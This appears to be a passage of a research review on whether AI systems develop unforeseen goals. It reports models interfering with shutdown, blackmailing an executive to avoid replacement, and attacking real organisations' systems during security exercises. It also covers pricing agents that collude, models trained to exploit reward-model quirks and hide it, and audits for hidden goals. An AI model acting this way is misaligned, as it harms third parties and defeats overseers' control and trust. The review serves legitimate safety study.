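The original theorems describe agents that always act perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to imperfect agents, provided that changing the agents' goals can redirect them from one outcome to another. Suppose our agent reaches its favourite state 70 percent of the time and each of the other three 10 percent of the time. Its chance of ending up in Off is ¼ × 0.7 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.25, the same as before, so mistakes alone do not remove the tendency.

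*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the result to trained networks, but only "insofar as" they optimise the reward developers trained them on. This condition can fail badly, as it did when the CoinRun agent ran past its coin. A network that has never encountered an off switch may also have learned nothing about what the switch does, even if avoiding the switch would be useful.

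### From useful to pursued

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes between something being useful to an agent and the agent trying to get it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow does not pursue it because doing so would take time and might fail. Similarly, a robot that wants only to deliver a bottle of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop new technology. Thorstad adds that it also matters how far an agent would go. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and fewer still want to rule the world. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity therefore has to show that AI agents would go to that extreme.

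Gallow then calculates what an agent with random desires would do. If it faces a single choice between two actions with different consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many situations, and towards actions that lead to more choices later.

An agent can prefer more choices without preferring survival. Suppose an agent can play up to five rounds of Russian roulette, and the game ends as soon as it declines a round. It can plan to play anywhere from zero to five rounds. If it is equally likely to adopt each of these six plans, it will pull the trigger at least once with a probability of 5/6. Of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, 2025)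 disputes even that one, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. An agent that is on can usually choose to do nothing, which produces the same outcomes as being off, so staying on adds options without removing any. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set of options, and may give something up or take some risk to get it. Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly about what counts as the same outcome. Gallow allows an agent to care about how an outcome came about, so such an agent might prefer being off to being on and idle.

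Tarsney also shows that we often can't say which of two options offers more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A vote lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table shows how much two agents would expect to gain:

| What the agent values | With a veto | With a vote |
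|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A forecaster who does not know an agent's goals cannot predict whether it will choose the veto or the vote, because an agent that is easy to please wants the veto and one that is hard to please wants the vote. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It is much less informative about agents that have powerful rivals and would run great risks by seeking power.

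### Features to be managed

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that developers should manage instrumental goals instead of treating them as faults to eliminate. Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which means that an end requires certain means, as a house requires bricks. If developers give an AI system a long task where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources even though nobody told it to. Other instrumental behaviour is accidental, as when an unusual request and an overlooked ability combine in a way no designer expected.

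This distinction helps with forecasting because someone who knows the task and the setting can predict the structural kind but not the accidental kind. But "necessity" is often too strong a word, as the robot with the milk shows. If a need depends on the task, the setting and the length of time, changing one of them may remove it. Fourie suggests shortening the period over which systems plan. This fits the toy case, in which an agent that cared only about its next step had no bias towards staying on.

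### Models that face being shut down

Several research groups have tested whether language models behave as these arguments predict. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also instructed it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

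Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3 had received two conflicting instructions and had prioritized finishing the problems. When they told it that complying with the shutdown mattered more than completing the task, it stopped interfering. This is strong evidence that o3 was not trying to stay on for its own sake. However, Schlatter and colleagues later found that some newer models sometimes interfered even when instructed not to.

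*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this kind of behaviour to the pursuit of goals, not to a survival instinct. Researchers could test this explanation by telling a model that being shut down will complete its task. A model that protects itself only to finish the task should then accept the shutdown, while one that values staying on for its own sake should still resist.

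### Models that face replacement

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model working as an email assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it, and also learned a secret it could use for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 percent.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment and one other study, and rates self-preservation in current models as only "weakly plausible". Both studies used artificial crises and gave the models explicit goals, so the models may have been following instructions or playing a role. In Lynch's scenarios, the model could protect its goal only by causing harm, so it might have treated the situation as a puzzle with one solution. Some models justified their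 actions as good for the company, not as a way to ensure their own survival.

One of Lynch and colleagues' results counts against the role-play explanation. Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. A model that was only role-playing should have committed blackmail at least as often when it recognised that the scenario was fictional. But what a model writes about its situation does not reliably show what it has concluded, so this evidence is not conclusive.

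*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test in which a model sees the same performance figures for two AI systems twice, first in the role of the system in use and then in the role of its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of these paired trials in which the model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, but recommends replacing it when it plays the replacement. The comparison controls for the quality of the two systems but not for role-play, since a model might argue for whichever side it is given.

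A single rate can also combine very different behaviours. *SurvAIval* (2026) distinguishes open objection, delay, concealment and direct interference, and separately records how far the agent goes towards preventing the outcome. Developers remain in control if a model argues against its replacement and then cooperates, but they may lose control if it only pretends to cooperate.

### Recklessness or a new goal?

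Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked a model to retrieve a secret from a target computer and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, described the first three incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. Its assessment of all four incidents, published that September, concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue.

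The faults Anthropic identified were this biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no evidence that any model had a goal beyond its assigned exercise. Researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence available to them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 usually carried on as evidence grew that its target was real, but it stopped when that evidence became unambiguous. A model with a hidden goal of gaining access to real systems would have had no reason to stop then. In some cases, models tried to abandon the exercise, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of continuing at any cost.

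Mythos 5 tried to find money for a service it needed for its attack, and when that failed, it found a free alternative. Seeking resources this way is an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro described, but the model apparently sought only what the exercise required. The case shows that an agent can do serious harm while pursuing the goal its developers gave it, even if it doesn't seek power or survival for their own sake.

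In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may not apply to real systems. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

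The company's pre-release tests had not indicated that misconduct this serious was likely. Someone who knew only the theory of instrumental convergence could have predicted that a model persistently pursuing a goal would look for useful resources, but not that it would explain away the evidence that its victims were real.

### When the forecast is reliable

We have good reason to expect a system to try to preserve itself if it has a goal that extends beyond the moment of shutdown, understands that shutdown would prevent it from achieving that goal, and can act to avoid being shut down. A complex system does not necessarily meet these conditions. An ant colony has no concept of its own end, and a chatbot answering one question gains little from staying on afterwards. An agent that must run a business for a year comes much closer to meeting the conditions, and it also has more use for money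 and computing power.

Even for such an agent, a forecaster can use the argument to predict what the agent will find useful, but not how much it will give up to get it. A strong chess program protects its queen in most positions but sacrifices it when that wins the game. Likewise, an agent that values survival only as a means should let its developers switch it off when that serves its goal better than surviving, and a forecaster who doesn't know the goal can't tell when that will be.

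## Do groups of AI systems pursue ends that none of their members has?

Companies have begun to let AI systems set prices, and each system must respond to the others' prices. Such a market resembles an ant colony more closely than a single network does, because its members are separate agents that adjust to one another. It is also easier to study than a colony, because researchers can ask one model the same question hundreds of times, then run a group of copies and check whether the single model's answers predict what the group does.

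### Why high prices can last without an agreement

Regulators worry most about tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each chooses a high or a low price every week. The table shows one shop's weekly profit:

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | £10 | £2 |
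| Own price is low | £15 | £6 |

If the shops compete for only one week, each earns more with the low price whatever the other charges, so both charge it and earn £6. If they compete every week, each can charge the high price for as long as the other does, and switch permanently to the low price if the other undercuts it. A shop that undercuts then gains £5 that week but loses £4 in every later week.

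Whether undercutting pays depends on the shop's patience. If the shop values £1 next week as much as 90p today, keeping the price high is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, or £100, while undercutting is worth 15 + 6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or £69. If it values £1 next week at only 50p, undercutting is worth £21 and keeping the price high only £20. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition, which both sellers must meet:

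patience needed = (undercutting profit − high-price profit) / (undercutting profit − low-price profit)

For our shops, this is (15 − 10) / (15 − 6) = 0.56. Extending the model so that the rival notices only half of all price cuts raises the figure to 0.71.

Two patient shops could also charge the low price for ever. Theory shows which outcomes can last but not which one particular sellers will reach, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Researchers have to run the market to find that out.

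### Programs that learned to charge more

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Other economists have since shown that similar prices can arise simply because programs stop experimenting too early. The result also depends on the market. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other learning programs in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices.

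Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer then tested language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see the prices and its own sales from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability than when it included a statement that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

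To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned some runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more than it had the first time. Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first prompt and 29 percent with the second.

There is also evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that in local German petrol markets with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests that the programs were responding to each other, since software that simply set better prices should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. But the stations chose whether to adopt the software, so the markets where both did may have differed from the others in other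 ways.

### Which differences between sellers weaken collusion

Keppo and colleagues used their model to predict that collusion would weaken if one seller was impatient or could not see its rival's past prices. They tested this with agents based on an open DeepSeek model, whose instructions specified how much to value future profit. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, was 1.47. A monopolist would have charged 1.92. They ran each pairing ten times:

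| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two models that value only the current round | 1.47 | 0% |
| One of each | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient models, one unable to see past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program | 1.51 to 1.58 | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 1.78 | 21% |

Both predictions were right about the direction of the change but not its size. In the theory, one seller that values only the current round makes collusion impossible, yet prices stayed 10 percent above the competitive level. The choice of model also mattered more than some of these differences. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 2.31, and a patient and an impatient one charged 2.00, which was still more than two patient DeepSeek sellers charged.

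Keppo and colleagues also report that adding enough sellers breaks up collusion. Prices averaged 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, and the five sellers never settled on a stable price. But they compared these prices with the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates that the competitive price with four sellers in the same kind of market is only 1.33. The four sellers were therefore charging about 23 percent above the competitive price, as large a markup as two sellers charged.

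### Markets of mixed models

Lee tested whether results for single models carry over to markets that mix them. In each market, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, each using one of four inexpensive models from different companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran each market 20 times and measured what share of a monopoly's extra profit the sellers captured. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because their prices drifted too high.

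A forecaster might expect a mixed market to fall at the average of its members' own markets, but it often did not:

| Market | Average of the members' own markets | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 48% | 73% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 52% | 33% |
| All four models | 40% | 2% |

These differences are uncertain. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the drop in the market with all four models remained statistically significant, and only on one of two tests.

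Lee attributes the pattern to the models' early behavior. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both nearly stopped adjusting their prices after about 30 rounds. A market with enough Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a high price. GPT kept changing its price, and only 6 of the 60 two-model markets with GPT settled, compared with 50 of the 60 without it. Someone who had measured opening prices and later adjustments might have predicted much of this, but Lee found the explanation after seeing the results.

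Prices also depend on how a company sets up its model. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round. When models instead saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for choosing prices, competition pushed prices down. A regulator who tested the model without knowing the set-up could therefore predict the wrong prices.

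Companies may also select for collusion without meaning to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) used a language model to try to raise profit by repeatedly rewriting the instructions shared by two pricing agents. After three rewrites, each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly level, and prices were steadier, including in new markets. Total profit did not change significantly, so the rewriting improved coordination more than earnings.

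### Does forbidding collusion work?

Experiments give conflicting results on whether an instruction is enough to prevent collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied pairs of firms that chose how much of each product to sell, and found that a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. Published rules with automatic penalties reduced severe collusion from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. But when Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1.

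Garra's result lies between these. A warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages for overcharging brought them close to that level, and adding a third seller that set random prices pushed them below the competitive level for a three-seller market. Penalties and new competitors change what a high price earns, so their effects are easier to predict than the effect of a warning, which depends on how a particular model interprets it.

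### The naming game

It is hard to tell from prices whether a group has its own ends, because every seller wants profit and high prices can bring it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a game in which two agents, picked at random from a group, each choose a name from a list. No name is better than another, but both agents gain 100 points if they choose the same one and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent sees a record of its last five meetings but is not told that it belongs to a group.

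In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter, although the rules rewarded only agreement within a pair. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference in their first choices.

The researchers traced this bias in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first meeting and 48.7 percent in their second, which is consistent with no preference. In their third, they chose it 56.3 percent of the time. The difference came from how agents responded to failure. Agents that played M against Q, then Q against M, returned to M 84.8 percent of the time. When the letters were reversed, agents returned to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. As M became more common, agents succeeded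 with it more often, which made them still more likely to choose it.

Ashery and colleagues describe the group's preference for one of two letters as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias, which is true if individuals are tested only on their first choice. But single agents already treated the two letters differently after certain histories, so testing one agent more thoroughly would have revealed the source of the group's preference.

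### Predicting a group from tests of its members

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) carried out that more thorough test in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words to choose from and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different histories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each history, then simulated groups by drawing choices from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups of real language models and took little enough computation to run for much larger groups.

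In experiments with language models, a group can strengthen its members' initial preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 percent of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a small trial could be a poor guide to how a large group will behave.

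Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, applied the same approach to posts spreading through a social network of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw a post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers asked a single agent about each combination 200 times. An agent may get several chances to share as more of its contacts do so, so they calculated:

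chance of having shared = 1 − (chance of declining the first time × chance of declining the second time × …)

If an agent shares with probability 0.1 after one contact has shared, 0.2 after a second has and 0.5 after a third has, the chance that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

Forecasts based on these measurements closely matched the full simulations, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to spread through most of the network. The forecasts failed when they ignored how many contacts each agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. On a network where a few agents had very many contacts, forecasts that averaged over the number of contacts had a mean error of 17 to 38 percentage points.

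These are among the most accurate predictions from components of any complex system. They succeed partly because the experiments are simple. Each agent's choice depends only on a short description that researchers can reproduce exactly, and Baumann and Starnini say that the agreement is therefore expected. An agent that remembers months of conversation would have far too many possible histories to test. The researchers also treated whole language models as the components, so they could measure each model's behaviour instead of deriving it from the weights.

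When measurements are less complete, better forecasts of individuals may not produce better forecasts of the group. Suppose one program wrongly predicts the opinions of 10 percent of agents, always in the same direction, while another is wrong about 20 percent but equally often in each direction. The first predicts individuals better but misjudges the group's overall opinion by ten percentage points, and the second gets it exactly right. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) examined 9,455 recorded discussions among groups of 32 agents. Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings, but how much this helped to forecast the group varied with the conditions.

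Developers can also test the group directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reduces the compute this takes by having each model write a strategy once instead of asking it for a decision every round.

### A shared goal or an equilibrium?

The word "collusion" suggests that sellers jointly pursue high prices. Economists usually explain the same prices as a Nash equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal meaning, but the distinction also matters for prediction. If the group's goal is to maximise joint profit, it should lower prices that are too high as well as raise those that are too low. If the sellers are in an equilibrium, the forecast depends on what each would gain by deviating and how soon its rivals would notice.

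In 4 of Lee's 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the sellers' behaviour fits neither the pursuit of joint profit nor self-interest. Prices settled at 3.00, although a monopolist would have charged 2.05, and each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit. A group maximising joint profit would have lowered its prices. A self-interested seller would have done so too, since Lee's demand formula implies that a seller who cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 13 times as much in that round. The threat of a return to competitive prices should not have deterred it, because all the sellers would have earned more at those prices. Yet in their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. The best predictor of these prices was the models' habit of opening at 3.00 and then rarely changing it.

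The equilibrium account is more useful in most of the other pricing experiments, because it correctly predicted that impatience and missing information would lower prices. At least some of the sellers also probably have high prices as a goal. Words such as "collusion" appeared in the notes of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek agents in 21 to 34 percent of rounds. Such notes may not reveal the real reasons for a choice, but Fish and colleagues showed that changing the notes can change the price.

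The naming game is a better example of an emergent goal. No agent had any reason to want the whole group to use M, yet when Ashery and colleagues started a group of Llama 3.1 agents with everyone using Q, the group switched to M without any outside push. M is therefore an attractor for the group, but the group would not necessarily pursue M if circumstances changed. If the researchers had rewarded agents for choosing different letters, the agents would presumably have stopped converging on M, because they were trying to score points and converged on M only as a result.

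## What can developers do about goals they did not foresee?

Flint and colleagues could forecast what groups of agents would do because each agent had only 1,365 possible histories. Nobody can test a large language model so thoroughly. Forecasts from training data, inoculation prompting and hazard analysis reduce surprises, but developers will still sometimes train a model with a goal they did not predict. They can search for such goals after training and design systems in which an unforeseen goal is less likely or does less damage.

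### Searching for a planted goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic secretly gave a model a goal and challenged four teams to find it. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. In the documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these preferences without admitting it. The model also exploited preferences left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned the goal of seeking high scores rather than 47 separate habits.

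Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. One team's failure is weak evidence that this access matters, but later work with AI auditors also suggests that it does. The AI auditors succeeded with an interpretability tool trained on the invented documents and failed with a similar tool trained on other text. This is discouraging, because there may be no documents that reveal a goal nobody planted.

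The Transformer Circuits article tests a tool that depends less on such documents. One network describes the model's internal activity in plain English, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. With these descriptions, an AI auditor could identify the hidden goal without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the goal that connected chocolate to the model's other habits.

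The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers trust only themes that recur. The describing network started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the invented documents. Giving the auditor more data did not always help. When it could search only the pretraining text, it often looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. When it could also search the later training data, it spent most of its time there and did worse.

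Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right:

| Auditor's tools, in addition to conversation | Success rate |
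|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Records of automated stress tests | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stress tests, the auditor noticed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but noticed a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

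These success rates probably overstate the auditor's ability, because it knew that every model had exactly one behaviour to find. Someone auditing a real model does not know how many unwanted goals it has, if any, so cannot tell when to stop looking. AI auditors can also miss subtle misconduct. The research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) reports an exercise in which auditors caught models that openly sabotaged their work, but only because people read the transcripts themselves.

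### Working backwards from the reward

Developers can also try to work out what their training really rewarded. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Their program, Obj-Disco, builds a description of the reward in ordinary language:

1. It finds prompts for which the description so far predicts the reward badly.
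2. A language model reads how the answers to these prompts changed during training and suggests objectives that could explain the change, such as writing longer answers.
3. The program picks the suggestion that most reduces the error. It keeps this objective only if other language models can score answers against it consistently and the scores follow a regular trend during training.
4. It repeats these steps up to a set number of objectives, giving each a weight.

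The researchers checked the descriptions by training new models on them alone. These models earned more than 90 percent as much of the original reward as models trained directly on it.

Another test used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One of the resulting descriptions gave a weight of 0.35 to specific practical advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Obj-Disco found an unwanted objective in 20 of 34 trials, while showing a language model a random sample of answers never revealed one.

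Explaining 90 percent may not be enough. Permissiveness had a low weight, so a description that omitted it would still have explained most of the reward but missed the objective that mattered most for safety. Obj-Disco describes what training rewarded, which may not be what the model learned to pursue. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" would have explained the reward equally well.

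### What single neurons reveal

A neural network's neurons have turned out to be easier to understand than most researchers believed. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Some jobs look like several until one sees how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

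Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that researchers could describe neurons concisely and predict when they would be active. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of cases. An earlier paper that Steinhardt co-wrote, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), showed that researchers can trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

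These findings remove one obstacle to predicting a network from its parts, but understanding a neuron is still far from understanding a goal. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, and a goal that influences behaviour in many situations probably involves more. The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost the same. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 percent of its neurons and the smallest needs 37.9 percent, but the largest needs about twenty times as many in total.

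testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares these results with the field's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. By that standard, the results are a beginning. Researchers describe a neuron from the texts that activate it, and the description may not hold for a kind of text they did not try.

Neurons are already useful for more modest purposes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work. It now does more work on immediate problems, such as detecting misbehaviour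 that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

### Designing systems that need less prediction

In a 2023 essay, Steinhardt also proposed ways to make emergent goals rarer or less harmful. Most of these proposals are based on a comparison with another complex system, so the evidence from AI matters more than the comparison.

One proposal is to avoid penalties that start weak and gradually strengthen. A low dose of antibiotics kills most bacteria but spares the most resistant, whose descendants may then survive a higher dose. Steinhardt fears that developers could produce deceptive models in the same way. If a model's first overseers are easy to fool, it can learn crude tricks and refine them as the overseers improve. Strict supervision from the start gives crude tricks no reward, and because training changes behaviour in small steps, it may then never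 reach the sophisticated ones. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass each new version of a test meant to stop them copying themselves faster, which supports this worry.

Penalties can also teach a model to conceal its behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models confessed much less often but kept their hidden behaviours. The researchers intended this result, but a developer could produce it by accident by penalising every admission of a bad goal. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it. Strict supervision therefore has to detect the behaviour itself. One of Steinhardt's readers doubted that anyone could do this for a model much more capable than its overseers.

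Steinhardt also suggests giving models limited aims, much as financial regulators limit a bank's exposure to certain risks. Developers would train a model to stop pursuing various goals after a certain point, hoping it learns restraint in general. For example, a model asked to increase a shop's sales might stop once they had risen by 5 percent. Turner's theory offers some support, because an agent that cares only about its next step has no bias towards staying switched on. But a model trained this way might learn a rule about sales instead of restraint, which would be another case of goal misgeneralisation. A limited aim also doesn't restrict how a model pursues it. For example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation while trying to complete a single security exercise.

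Another proposal is to use diverse models, which could act as checks on one another. If every company uses copies of one model, an unwanted goal in that model will appear everywhere, and the copies are unlikely to oppose it. Cloud and colleagues' experiment supports this proposal, because a preference for owls passed much more easily between copies of one original model than between models from different families. Lee's pricing experiments are less clear, since mixing models seemed to weaken collusion in some markets and strengthen it in others.

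Steinhardt warns that diversity could make the goals of the whole population worse, an argument he credits to Hendrycks. Suppose 1,000 AI agents run businesses, and ten of them care only about growth. If the ten double in number every year while the others stay at 990, then after ten years they will make up 91 percent of the population. Competition will have made their goal the most common one without changing any agent's goal. If all the agents had started with the same modest goal, competition could not have favored one goal over another.

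Following Gall, Steinhardt also argues that large safe systems often grow out of small safe ones. Developers should therefore instil good behaviour throughout pretraining, including a willingness to be shut down, rather than relying on fine-tuning to correct a badly formed model. There is good evidence that early training matters. According to the January 2026 digest, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI partway through training reduced misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent. But a safe small model does not guarantee a safe large one. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o showed misaligned behaviour more often than GPT-4o mini did.

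Finally, developers could decide not to build certain systems. Synthetic biologists recognise that some organisms, such as engineered viruses, may be too dangerous to make, and Steinhardt thought in 2023 that machine learning needed more of this attitude. Developers would need to identify dangerous types of system, but they wouldn't need to predict each system's particular goal. Programs that copy themselves are an obvious candidate, because selection would favour the copies that survive and spread, whatever their designers wanted. The case for not building them rests mainly on theory, since nobody can observe what an unbuilt system would have done. Abstaining also achieves little if a competitor builds the system anyway.

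### Can developers learn by trial and error?

An AI developer can train a model again with one change, copy it, inspect every weight and replay its decisions, while a central bank cannot rerun a recession with a different interest rate. Steinhardt's critics therefore have good reason to expect AI to be easier to control than an economy, even if both are complex systems.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. Descriptions of its internal activity showed that it represented the user as Russian well before it answered, even when nothing in the question had yet suggested this. Researchers guessed that someone had translated questions in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. Nobody had predicted this behaviour, but developers could observe it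 repeatedly and trace it to a probable cause.

Repeating tests also helps developers find rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, then 3,000 independent tests have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

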